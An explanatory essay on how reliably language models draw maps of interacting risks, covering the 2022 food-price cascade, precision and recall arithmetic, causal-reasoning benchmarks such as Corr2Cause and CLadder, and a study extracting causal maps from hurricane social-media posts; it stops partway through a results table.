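# How reliable are language models at mapping interacting risks across domains?

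## What a map of interacting risks is, and what would make one right

A risk map is a diagram of how dangers in different fields trigger each other. Its nodes are risks or conditions, such as a drought, a rise in the price of gas or a government's debt. An arrow from one node to another means that a change in the first causes a change in the second. Governments, insurers, investors and researchers draw these maps to understand risks beyond their own specialisms. Drawing one by hand usually takes workshops and a lot of reading, so people have begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for part of the work. A model can produce many plausible arrows in seconds, but judging how many are right is harder and depends on what counts as right.

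The maps belong to the study of systemic risk. An ordinary risk concerns one firm, one bridge or one harvest. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* (Gambhir, Albert and colleagues, 2025) defines systemic risk as the potential for individual failures to spread until a whole system breaks down, and possibly other systems with it. This spreading is called a cascade. According to *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk* (Liu and Renn, 2025), Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern introduced the newer term "polycrisis" in 1999, but it reached a wide public only at the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting in January 2023. The paper compares eight definitions and finds that they pick out almost identical features. The definition from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, describes crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and do more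 harm together than they would have done separately. Several disasters in one year are therefore a polycrisis only if some of them caused or worsened others.

### From a war to the price of bread

Food prices were already rising when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *Predicting the Potential Impact of Emergency on Global Grain Security* dates the start of the rise to 2020 and names many causes, including the pandemic, with the war as an additional one. Gambhir and colleagues point to supply chains stretched by the recovery after the lockdowns, floods in Pakistan and drought in the Horn of Africa.

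The invasion then disrupted energy and food supplies at once. Farming depends on energy, both as fuel and as the natural gas that goes into fertiliser, and in rich countries these energy costs can make up 40 to 50% of the variable cost of growing a crop. Russia was also the world's largest exporter of fertiliser. Together, Russia and Ukraine supplied nearly 12% of the calories traded between countries, according to figures in *Countries’ vulnerability to food supply disruptions caused by the Russia–Ukraine war*.

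Some of the ways people reacted made things worse. *Impacts of the Russia-Ukraine War on Global Food Security* describes farmers in the United States and elsewhere switching from wheat and maize, which need a lot of fertiliser, to soy, which needs little and is mainly used for animal feed and biofuel. Governments tried to keep food at home, and the number of countries restricting food exports rose from 3 to 26. Food price inflation peaked at 13.6% in January 2023, against 8.5% for consumer prices overall, according to figures Third World Network quotes from the UN's annual report on hunger. Over 60 million more people were in food crisis in 2022 than in 2021.

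The chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Máximo Torero Cullen, called the combination a "perfect storm", as UN News' *‘Perfect storm’ of global crises drove years of food price surges* (2025) reported. A storm of that kind is a coincidence of weather. A cascade is a chain of causes, and whoever draws it has to commit to each step. Here the core of it, much simplified, is:

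invasion → gas price → fertiliser price → food price → acute hunger

Each arrow has a polarity. It is positive if cause and effect move in the same direction, as when more expensive gas makes fertiliser more expensive, and negative if they move in opposite directions, as when a larger harvest lowers the price of wheat. The sign of a path is the product of its arrows' signs. For example, drought shrinks the harvest (negative) and a smaller harvest raises the price (negative), so drought has a positive overall influence on the price.

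In the chain above, the arrow from gas to fertiliser is direct because no other node on the map stands between the two. The invasion affects food prices indirectly along this path, through gas and fertiliser. Whether a link counts as direct therefore depends on which nodes the mapmaker has chosen. The five nodes have four direct links, or ten links if indirect influences also count. An arrow straight from "invasion" to "food price" would show a real influence, but a model that added it would lose marks when scored against a map that admits only direct links.

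People mostly want such maps to give early warning and show where to intervene. *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) offers the Cascade Institute's method to governments, firms and communities that need to anticipate threats. Investors use published risk reports to supplement their own analyses and adjust their strategies. Another method, SysRisk, was used in the UK's recovery from COVID-19. Experts from different fields drew the cascades together, then marked "watchpoints", where data would show whether a cascade was under way, and points where a policy could interrupt it. Modellers can also run a map forward to produce scenarios, as they do with the Polycrisis Core Model. In all of these uses, a wrong arrow leads somebody to monitor, insure against or spend money on a connection that does not exist.

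### How a plausible arrow can be wrong

A link in the map is spurious if the causal influence it represents does not exist. Spurious links are hard to spot because they seldom look absurd.

Some risks occur together because they share a cause. In 2022, the invasion of Ukraine caused both gas shortages in Europe and a halt in grain shipments from Ukrainian ports. Somebody who saw only the two disruptions might well draw an arrow between them, but extra gas in Europe would not have moved any wheat out of Odesa. An arrow is correct only if changing the first node, and nothing else, would change the second. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, similarly argue that crises in two systems may coincide because both systems share a slow pressure, such as climate heating. If that is the only connection, the correct map has an arrow from the shared stress to each crisis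 and none between the crises.

Other arrows point the wrong way. Humanitarian funding for food security, which goes up when hunger does, was about $3.5 billion in 2008 and $12 billion in 2022. A map with a positive arrow from aid to hunger would have cause and effect reversed. Governments imposed export bans because prices had risen, and the bans then pushed prices up further, so both arrows are correct and form a feedback loop. The direction is especially easy to get wrong between fields. *The Polycrisis* (Mackenzie and Sahay, 2022) opens with Sri Lanka in March 2022, where a debt crisis was disrupting daily life, food and fuel were unavailable or exorbitantly priced, and protests were growing. The arrow there ran at least partly from debt to food, whereas in a familiar account of that year, high food prices strained budgets and led to unrest.

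Two risks can also be linked only because texts mention them together. The historian Adam Tooze, who helped to popularise the word polycrisis, once listed pandemic, drought, floods, storms, wildfires and the threat of a third world war in a single sentence. Nothing in the list shows that wildfires cause war. Alastair Benn, who quotes it in Engelsberg Ideas' *Polycrisis?*, argues that a constant feed of shocks makes connections between disparate events seem plausible where none may exist. Benn had human readers in mind, but there is reason to extend his worry to language models, because they learn from patterns in how words occur together and writing about global risk repeatedly puts the same few dozen words side by side.

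### Two ways a language model draws a map

In extraction, the user supplies texts, such as two hundred reports from aid agencies, and asks the model for every cause they mention, its effect and the polarity. A person or a program then merges different names for the same thing ("fertiliser costs", "the price of urea") into one node, and the list of pairs becomes a network. In generation, the user supplies only a topic or a list of risks, and the model fills in the arrows from what it learned in training. The user can request the whole diagram at once or ask separately, for each ordered pair (A, B), whether a change in A causes a change in B.

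Extraction and generation fail in different ways. Extraction repeats the errors and omissions in its source texts, and merging the extracted links can create paths that no report supports. Suppose one report links drought to "prices", meaning maize prices, and another links "prices", meaning crude oil prices, to shipping costs. If a careless merge treats the two as the same thing, the map shows a path from drought to shipping costs, which neither report claims. Generated arrows have no source text to check them against, and on the diagram an association learned in training looks the same as a known cause. The two methods can also overlap, because a model told to use only the supplied text can still add arrows from its prior knowledge.

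### Faithful, agreed, true

People who call a risk map reliable may mean any of three things.

People who call a map of interacting risks right may mean that it is faithful to its source. Each link then has source support, meaning that a given text states or implies it. A reader can settle this by checking each link against the text.

People who call a map right may instead mean that it agrees with experts. The usual test is to count the links it shares with a reference map, most often one made by specialists.

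Most users care about whether the map is true, so that changing the cause really would change the effect. A map can do well on one of these standards and badly on another. Suppose a news item mentions only that the war held up grain ships, and a model extracts from it an arrow from fertiliser prices to what farmers plant. The arrow is true, as the American switch to soy shows, but it is unfaithful, because that link isn't in the item. The opposite failure is more worrying. According to Gambhir and colleagues, the IMF, the World Bank and the FAO did not foresee the food price rises of 2008 even a year earlier. A map extracted without error from those institutions' outlooks would have been faithful and would have agreed with some of the best-placed experts in the world, but it would probably have given no warning of the price rises.

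We can partly test whether a single link is true if it recurs. Energy prices influenced food prices in 2008 and again in 2022. In March 2026 the FAO's index of food commodity prices rose 2.4% in a month, and the organisation named energy costs from the conflict in the Near East as the main driver. These episodes are decent evidence for that one link. A whole global cascade is harder to test because it happens only once or twice in a generation and has many causes acting at the same time. We also can't observe what would have happened if Russia had not invaded Ukraine. Simulation is of limited help, since even a model carefully calibrated on past data can drift far from reality if a process that is negligible today becomes dominant later.

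Statistics can also mislead. *Food security indicators* (2025), a chapter of the UN's hunger report, shows that the average cost of a healthy diet rose from 4.01 to 4.46 dollars a day between 2022 and 2024, adjusted for purchasing power, while the share of the world's population facing hunger fell from 8.7 to 8.2%. These trends don't justify removing the arrow "dearer food → more hunger" from a map, because incomes also grew and part of the fall in hunger reflects new data from India. In Africa, hunger kept rising and passed 20% of the population in 2024.

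### Experts dispute the maps too

Because it is so hard to establish how risks truly interact, most tests use expert maps as the reference, and these are less reliable than the word "reference" suggests. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* covers 33 risks and ranks inequality as the most interconnected. Its connections record informed opinion, drawn from a survey in which over 1,300 leaders and experts considered what each risk might lead to, and the Forum stresses that it does not offer predictions. In *Global Systemic Stresses*, Lawrence and colleagues write that nearly all the annual risk reports struggle to show how their threats are causally connected. Even after years of research on the 2008 crisis, the importance of many factors remains contested. Some accounts of it include financial speculation, so a model that draws an arrow from speculation to food prices may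 be marked right against one team's map and wrong against another's.

Some critics doubt the whole exercise. The political scientist Daniel Drezner accepts that an interconnected world could suffer an interconnected catastrophe, but he writes in *So you're worried about a polycrisis* that warnings of a polycrisis "assume the existence of powerful negative feedback effects that may not actually exist". (Drezner uses "negative" to mean harmful; in system modelling, a negative feedback dampens change.) The economist Noah Smith, quoted in a Resilience article that sets out to rebut him, thinks believers underrate the mechanisms by which economies and political systems push back against shocks. Niall Ferguson calls the polycrisis "just history happening", according to Homer-Dixon's essay on the critics.

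Drezner doubts that some of the arrows on a risk map exist, and Smith thinks mapmakers leave out arrows of the opposite sign, such as high prices leading to new supply. Events from 2021 to 2023 partly support Smith, because food inflation began to fall during 2023, whereas on a map with only reinforcing loops it would have risen without end. They give less support to Drezner's doubts. The link from energy to food is about as well established as anything in this field, and 60 million more people were in food crisis. The critics seem right about some arrows and wrong about others, so someone has to check each one.

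### Counting the arrows that are right

Three numbers recur in almost every test of a model's map. Precision is the share of the links the model drew that are in the reference map. Recall is the share of the links in the reference map that the model drew. Suppose the reference map has ten links and the model draws eight, of which six match. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

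F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for this map is 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot get a high F1 by drawing every possible arrow (perfect recall, very low precision) or by drawing only one safe arrow. Precision, recall and F1 all measure agreement with the reference map, so if the model finds a real link that the experts forgot, its precision goes down.

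Precision also depends on how rare real links are. In a map of 50 risks, each risk could influence each of the other 49, which makes 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs. If 5% of these are real links, there are about 122. A fairly good model judging every pair might recognise 80% of the real links and wrongly accept only 10% of the pairs that have no link.

| | Real link | No link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
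| Model draws an arrow | 98 | 233 | 331 |
| Model draws nothing | 24 | 2,095 | 2,119 |
| Total | 122 | 2,328 | 2,450 |

The finished map has 331 arrows, and 98 of them are right. That is a precision of about 30%, with a recall of 80% and an F1 of 0.43. Yet the model judged almost 90% of the pairs correctly. It had about nineteen chances to invent a link for every chance to find one, and a small error rate on a very large pile of non-links outweighs a high success rate on a small pile of links. (Plain accuracy is useless as a measure here. A model that drew no arrows at all would be right about 95% of the pairs.)

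The general formula, with b for the share of pairs that are real links, r for recall and f for the share of non-links that the model wrongly accepts, is:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Even if the model found every real link, precision would rise only to about 34%. Precision depends more on f, the share of non-links the model accepts. For nine arrows out of ten to be right, with recall still at 80%, the model could accept only about one non-link in 200, where it now accepts one in ten. Precision also depends on b, the share of pairs that are real links, and nobody knows its true value for global risks. If b were 20%, the same model would produce a map that was two-thirds right. Maps that count indirect influences contain more real links than maps that do not, so the same model can look much better or worse depending on whether indirect influences count.

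A cascade is harder to get right than a single arrow, because every arrow on its path must be right. At 30% precision, and on the rough assumption that errors are independent, a three-arrow path has about a 3% chance of being entirely right. At 80% precision, the chance is still only about one in two.

The map of 331 arrows is still rather useful as a list of candidates. It cuts 2,450 pairs down to a number that a small team could check one by one in a few days, and it includes four-fifths of the real links. But readers may not recognize the diagram as a list of candidates, because all 331 arrows are drawn the same way and look equally certain, and the 24 real links that the model missed don't appear at all.

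## Tests of causal reasoning: recalling known causes and inferring new ones

When a language model draws a risk map from only a list of risks, it can get a causal arrow between two of them right in two ways. The link may have been stated in its training data, as many articles explain that higher gas prices raise fertiliser prices, or the model may have inferred it from other information in that data. The distinction doesn't matter for gas and fertiliser, but it matters a lot for pairs of risks that hardly anyone has written about, which include many cross-domain links. Since 2023, researchers have built tests to separate recall from inference. Scores have risen so much that the first results are out of date, though some of the objections to them are still relevant.

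### Naming the cause in a familiar pair

The simplest test is to give a model the names of two variables and ask which one causes the other, such as whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude. Random guessing gets half of these right. Statistical methods, which work from measurements, struggle with this task because a correlation between two variables usually fits either direction equally well. A language model gets only the names, which are enough to answer the question about altitude and temperature.

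Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on such pairs in their 2023 paper *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, and the models beat the existing statistical methods. According to an updated version of the survey *Deep Causal Learning* (2022), the models also answered 92% of counterfactual questions (what would have happened if something had been different) correctly, 20 points above the previous best. They scored 86% on identifying the necessary and sufficient causes in short cases.

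The pair test leaves out the hard part of mapping risks, which is deciding whether two risks are linked at all. Every pair in the test has a causal link, so the model only has to find the direction, whereas most pairs of risks have no link. *ACCESS* (2025) comes closer to the mapping task. The model sees two events described in general terms and chooses between "x causes y", "y causes x" and "no causal relation". The test covers 1,494 pairs with a real link and 1,000 pairs drawn at random. *ACCESS* calls the accuracies "fairly humble". The best model it tested was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models would presumably do better. But random pairs are also easier to reject than the unlinked pairs on a risk map, where each risk was included because somebody thought it mattered to the others.

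### Working out causes from correlations

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) used variables with no meaning so that models couldn't answer by recalling known causes. An item in their test, Corr2Cause, is roughly as follows. A closed system has three variables, A, B and C. A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. Does it follow that A directly causes C?

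Suppose A is drought, B is a dock strike and C is the price of grain, in a closed system, meaning one with no hidden causes. A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. If the price caused both, or were a step between them, droughts and strikes would tend to occur together. They don't, so A and B must each cause C. Now suppose A and B do correlate, but become independent once C is held fixed. Three causal diagrams fit that pattern: A causes C, which causes B; B causes C, which causes A; or C causes both. A causes C in only the first, so the correct answer is that the conclusion doesn't follow. A conclusion follows only if it holds in every diagram that fits the correlations.

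The items have two to six variables. About 85% of the answers in the test set are "no", so Jin and colleagues report F1 on the "yes" answers instead of accuracy. The best of the 17 models they tried scored 33.4. It was BART MNLI, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 scored 29.1, not far above guessing.

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave the same test to two reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

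| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15.1 | 31.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 20.9 | 47.7 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 53.3 | 81.8 | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 70.2 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 73.4 | 87.7 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 90.9 | 77.8 | 83.8 |

The four prompts follow the PC algorithm, a textbook procedure. The model joins every correlated pair with a line, then deletes the line wherever the item lists an independence between the two. Next it finds where two arrows must meet, as they did at the grain price, and works out which other directions follow. Finally, it checks the claim against every diagram that is still possible. Both models did the early steps almost perfectly and made most of their errors in the final check. Even the single prompt named the algorithm and listed its steps, so some of the improvement over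 GPT-4 comes from those instructions rather than the model.

The models that Jin and colleagues trained on the test's own examples learned what the items looked like, and did much worse when the variables were renamed or the claims reworded. A version of RoBERTa scored 94.7 on the original test, 67.9 when the alphabet was reversed so that A became Z and B became Y, and 55.5 when the claims were reworded. A GPT-3 model with the same kind of training fell from 85.5 to 47.0 on the reversed alphabet. Stepwise prompting seems to avoid this problem. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) found that it helped five language models, and that the results held under new variable names and new wording.

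So the 2023 scores don't show the limit of today's language models. Even o3-mini dates from early 2025, and several generations have followed it. But the choice of model still matters a good deal. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, ran Corr2Cause on open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which an agency might run on its own machines, and got scores between 22 and 35.

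### Formal questions with every number supplied

CLadder, also from 2023 and also led by Zhijing Jin, is a set of yes-or-no questions on which guessing gets 50%. The questions cover the three levels of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation: which things occur together, what would happen if we changed something, and what would have happened had things been different. A program writes the questions and computes the answers. A simple question on the middle level has this form: "Irrigation affects the harvest. The chance of a good harvest is 40% without irrigation and 70% with it. Will irrigating increase the chance of a good harvest?"

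Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the original CLadder program. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right and GPT-4 got 71.0%. GPT-5.5 got 94.7% when it reasoned before answering and 81.4% when it did not. It did about as well on the original release's items with unfamiliar content, scoring 95.2% on those with causal relations that contradict common sense and 94.1% on those with nonsense words. CLadder is therefore close to solved as a benchmark.

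Clarke and colleagues doubt that CLadder was ever a good measure of reasoning. In the irrigation item, anyone can get the answer by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. In another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "does" or "does not". The researchers trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier that cannot read, on features such as question length, the first few probabilities and the presence of certain words, and it scored 87%. CLadder items have been on the public internet for three years, so newer models have probably had the chance to learn the same shortcuts. Four small open models that started between 52% and 64% all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 examples.

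They also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal diagram, without which the answer doesn't strictly follow, lowered the scores of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Without the probabilities, the models should have done no better than chance, but they scored 11 to 21 points above it. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the word "hard" was removed from "hard-working".

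This is good evidence that a high CLadder score proves little, but weaker evidence that the models can't reason. Dai and colleagues generated random questions about interventions and counterfactuals and found that a simpler calculation would give the right answer to 58% of them. A sensible person without the diagram would assume the simpler calculation applies and usually be right. When the numbers are removed, a model can still guess from the words that irrigation is good for harvests. It would then be filling a gap in the evidence from recall with no sign of this to the reader, which is a separate problem on a risk map.

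Results on a similar test, CounterBench, conflict. Clarke and colleagues found that leading models all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is chance. But Dai and colleagues measured two open Olmo models at 58% and 68%, where Clarke and colleagues reported 50% for both. Clarke and colleagues' prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may explain part of the gap. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the near-chance scores deserve little weight. Dai and colleagues also read 50 CLadder questions and found 8 of them faulty. If that rate held throughout, a perfect reasoner who guessed on the faulty questions would score about 92%, so differences between models that score above 90% probably mean nothing.

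### The causal parrots argument

The best-known sceptical case comes from Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*. It goes like this:

1. Observations alone, however many, cannot settle what an intervention would do. Some causal assumption has to come from outside the data. (This is a theorem in Pearl's framework.)
2. A language model learns by predicting text, and nothing in its design represents causal mechanisms.
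3. Text does contain causal facts that other people have established. An encyclopedia states that air gets colder with altitude, and a model can pick that up as one more pattern of words.
4. Whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to predict that text.

The conclusion is that models recite causal knowledge, correctly where their texts are correct and wrongly where they are not.

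Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, which Zečević and colleagues call a conjecture. They write that proving it would require identifying the source of the causal facts in the training data, showing that those facts are the answers that training rewards most, and showing that models give those answers. They judged the first two practically infeasible and tested only whether models give the right answers.

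Their evidence came from GPT-3 and two contemporaries, Luminous and OPT. On 20 questions of the type "if A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", the three scored 45%, 50% and 20%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 then got all 20 right, although an early version of the questions was online before its training. It also got 6 out of 6 on chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, whose effects no encyclopedia describes. The conjecture survives only if the general rule that causes chain together counts as a causal fact that the model read somewhere. That may well be true, but most people would call applying a general rule to a new case inference, which makes the argument much weaker.

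The more important reply for risk maps is that a parrot can still be useful, even if the whole argument is correct. An agricultural economist also learns most of what they know about fertiliser from reading. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, point out that a scientist building a causal diagram usually has a mixture of familiar and new variables, and that a model which has only memorised the literature can fill in the familiar part quickly. Zečević and colleagues concede something similar, since their framework considers whether a model has the fact, not how it learned it.

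I think that reply is right for causal links that the literature describes correctly, but it doesn't help with links that nobody has described or that the literature has backwards. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) draws the strict conclusion that models may assist a causal analysis but should not decide which causal links it includes.

### Diagrams the models have seen, and new ones

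A good score may partly reflect memory. Srivastava and colleagues took causal diagrams that researchers have used as test cases since the 1990s and gave GPT-4 only each diagram's name and list of nodes. For three small diagrams, including a well-known one of lung disease called Asia, GPT-4 reproduced every arrow (F1 1.00). For three larger ones, it scored between 0.36 and 0.49. They then used the same prompt on four diagrams that experts had published after the model's training ended, and it scored 0.00 on all four.

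Those zeros show that the model had not memorised the new diagrams, but it may still have known about their subjects. When asked what each node affects, one node at a time, the model reached an F1 of about 0.55 on a new diagram of Alzheimer's disease, against 0.93 on Asia. Part of that gap comes from memory and part from the difficulty of the Alzheimer's diagram, since the five experts behind it disagreed substantially. The 0.55 isn't a clean measure of inference either, because doctors knew some of the diagram's links, such as the effect of age on the brain, long before it was drawn. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same problem with its own set of recent texts, which may repeat a lot of older information.

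How the question was asked affected the results about as much as the age of the diagram did. The Alzheimer's diagram has 11 nodes and 19 arrows, so an arrow drawn at random between two nodes would be right about 17% of the time.

| New diagram | Precision, node by node | Precision, pair by pair | Precision of random arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
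| Bus delays in Sweden | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

When asked about each pair separately, the model accepted so many false links that its arrows for Alzheimer's disease were no better than random. True links are rare among the possible pairs, so false ones can easily outnumber them. The node-by-node method did far better on the two medical diagrams, though it still missed more than half of the true arrows. The pair-by-pair method missed even more. On the largest new diagram, with 63 nodes, the node-by-node method's F1 fell to 0.05, and the statistical methods did no better. These tests used old versions of GPT-4, and current models keep track of much longer material, so the figures show the weaknesses of the methods more than they predict how current models would score.

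Newer checks suggest that models have memorised some benchmarks much better than others. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested whether GPT-5-nano could list the arrows of five networks from their names alone. The model reproduced Asia almost perfectly but little or nothing of the other four. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) reports low recall of variable names on every benchmark tested except the Sachs network. The paper acknowledges that a model may have seen a diagram even if it can't recite it.

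### Changing the names, the facts and the order of telling

Renaming variable A to Z removes no information, so it should not change a sound reasoner's answers. But replacing "smoking" with "variable 3" keeps the model from using what it has learned about smoking, so a drop in the score measures how much the model relied on the name.

Variable names give models a lot of information. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), models predicted numbers from five examples, with and without the real variable names. When given the names, the models reasoned using knowledge that wasn't in the prompt, such as facts about incisors and molars when the data concerned teeth. Their predictions also improved. Across 20 datasets, the median gain in the share of variation explained was 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.17 for Qwen3.5-397B. The study tested prediction rather than causal reasoning, but a model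 drawing causal links between named risks can also use what it already knows about those risks.

Disguising variable names has affected results on causal diagrams less than one might expect. *DMCD* (2026) rewrote its variable descriptions in neutral language and saw a noticeable drop in only one group of datasets, from 0.42 to 0.33 in one case and from 0.61 to 0.49 in another. That method also uses measurements, which can compensate for the missing names. Disguised names may also still be informative. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged that those in Asia and Alarm, another standard network, gave about as many causal clues as the originals. Renaming can also be used to check a finished risk map, but only if the new names are uninformative.

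Changed facts are harmless when the prompt contains everything the model needs, as GPT-5.5's results on CLadder showed, but they are more dangerous when the model has to notice the change itself. *EconCausal* (2025) takes findings from published economics papers and tests whether models can identify each effect as positive, negative, mixed or absent. Some items pair the same cause and effect in two settings where the sign differs. Models did well when the setting was explicit, but tended to keep the familiar sign when the setting changed. Higher food prices, for instance, can raise the income of a farming household that sells grain and lower the real income of one that buys it. A map with a single arrow from "food prices" to "rural poverty" hides this difference, and a model is likely to supply whichever sign it has read more often.

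The order in which a story presents events can also mislead models. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) found that models did well when a narrative told causes before effects, and worse when it did not. They also relied on prior knowledge instead of what the story said, and became less accurate as the stories got longer. Asking for the causal diagram first made the answers more reliable. The study tested 2024 models, and the best current ones may no longer have trouble with the order of events. If they do, it could affect how they interpret news reports, which routinely give the outcome before explaining it.

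### What carries over to a map of risks

The ability to recall known causes carries over best to mapping risks. Many people have written about the link between energy prices and food prices, so a current model will almost certainly get its direction right. High scores on formal inference carry over much less, because the tests supply information that isn't available when mapping real risks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that each question in the CLadder test includes the causal diagram and all the numbers. Nobody can give a model the true diagram for inflation, drought and civil war, because that diagram is what the user is asking for.

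Wording affects accuracy even when a question contains all the necessary information. Dai and colleagues wrote questions about the same kinds of causal structure in symbols and in everyday prose. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 35.4% of the symbolic questions correctly and 19.8% of the prose ones. Even in the prose questions, each variable had exactly two possible values. "Erosion of social cohesion" has no agreed values, so any causal link a model draws to it depends on an assumed meaning, which the model usually leaves unstated. A fairly safe inference from these results is that vaguely defined variables produce more spurious links.

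The formal tests largely leave out feedback. Corr2Cause and the questions of Dai and colleagues allow no loops, and Jin and colleagues explain that cycles can make the problem arbitrarily hard. A model could therefore score 100 on Corr2Cause without being tested on a case like export bans, which result from high prices and push them higher. Corr2Cause also excludes hidden causes, although risks that rise together very often share one. Users can't tell from a single overall score which mistakes to look for. *CausalT5k* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for failing to separate shared causes, reverse causation and selection bias, which call for different corrections on a map.

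Pairs of risks that few texts discuss are the greatest worry, but the evidence about them is indirect. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) reviews earlier experiments which found that a model's ability to recall a fact depends largely on how often the fact occurs in training. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better on causal statements from a training collection than on statements outside it. It cites research suggesting that reliable memorisation takes more than a hundred repetitions. A link between fertiliser prices and the stability of a particular coalition government, for example, may not have been mentioned that often anywhere.

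A model can still reach such a link by combining steps that are each well documented, as GPT-4 did with Quab and Wahrg. But the prompts for those puzzles gave every step as true. On a risk map, the model supplies the steps itself, and its conclusion can be wrong even if each step is true. For example, fertiliser prices may raise food prices, and food prices may bring down governments, but the chain may not hold in a country where a subsidy keeps the price of bread steady.

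## Hurricanes Irma and Harvey: causal maps from social media compared with official reports

A chain of causes that usually holds may not hold in a particular place, so people who map a crisis often give the model texts from that crisis and ask it to extract the causal links. In *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026) tried this with posts about Hurricanes Irma and Harvey, which struck the United States in 2017. Posts about flooded roads and power cuts appear within hours, while detailed official reports take months to write. The researchers scored the maps that models extracted from the posts against maps based on the official reports. They also gave the models posts with no useful information, to see what links the models would still draw.

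### From a general storm diagram to a reference map

Jeong and colleagues built the reference maps from a general impact chain for storms. Climate and disaster specialists use these diagrams to show how a hazard leads to harm and what makes people or buildings vulnerable to it. The storm chain supplied the variables and a first set of links. Jeong and colleagues then checked the links against post-hurricane reports from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, and kept only those that the text explicitly supports. Two disaster response researchers reviewed the results.

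Harvey illustrates this pruning. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Harvey Report* (2018), the storm stalled near the Texas coast for four days and dropped more than 60 inches (1.5 metres) of rain. The rain caused catastrophic flooding, and at least 68 people died from the storm's direct effects. The report clearly supports arrows from rain to flooding and from flooding to deaths. A general storm diagram might well include an arrow to deaths from storm surge too, where storm surge is the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. Pruning would remove that arrow for Harvey, because the forecasters linked none of the direct deaths to the surge. They called this remarkable for a category 4 hurricane, in a passage reprinted in KSAT's *By the numbers report details Hurricane Harvey's massive punch* (2018).

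Other links need judgement. The forecasters attributed about 35 more deaths to indirect causes, including electrocution, car crashes and isolation from medical services. Readers might disagree about whether that is specific enough to support an arrow from blocked roads to deaths.

Impact chains are also a slightly odd starting point for a causal map. Massimiliano Pittore led the work behind the storm diagram. In later guidelines for the method, *Impact Chains*, Pittore, Cocuccioni and colleagues (2026) warn that impact chains are not causal networks and do not represent a specific event. Some of the connections, such as those between a vulnerability and an impact, aren't causal. Checking each link against a report on one storm fixes much of this, but the pruning only removes links, so it can't add the feedback loops that impact chains leave out. If a power cut stopped the pumps and the rising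 water then cut off more power, a model that drew both arrows would lose marks for at least one.

### Twenty thousand posts and a fixed list of variables

The 9,824 posts about Irma and 10,662 about Harvey came from two public collections, CrisisMMD and HumAID. The model received the type of disaster, a list of permitted variables and a batch of 20 posts. It had to return a (cause, effect) pair for every link that the posts stated or reasonably implied, using only variables on the list. A program then merged the pairs from all the batches into one map. The links had no polarity, meaning that they did not show whether a cause increased or decreased its effect.

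The fixed list of nodes makes the task easier than most real mapping, because the model couldn't invent vague nodes and nobody had to decide afterwards whether two differently worded nodes meant the same thing. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would choose what to put on a map.

Jeong and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Grok could also search social media. Each model drew each map ten times, and the table gives the averages. The last column is F1 for the links alone, calculated from those averages.

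| Storm and model | Node precision | Node recall | Link precision | Link recall | Reported F1 | F1, links only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irma, random maps | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Irma, Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Irma, GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Irma, Grok 4.3 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Harvey, random maps | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
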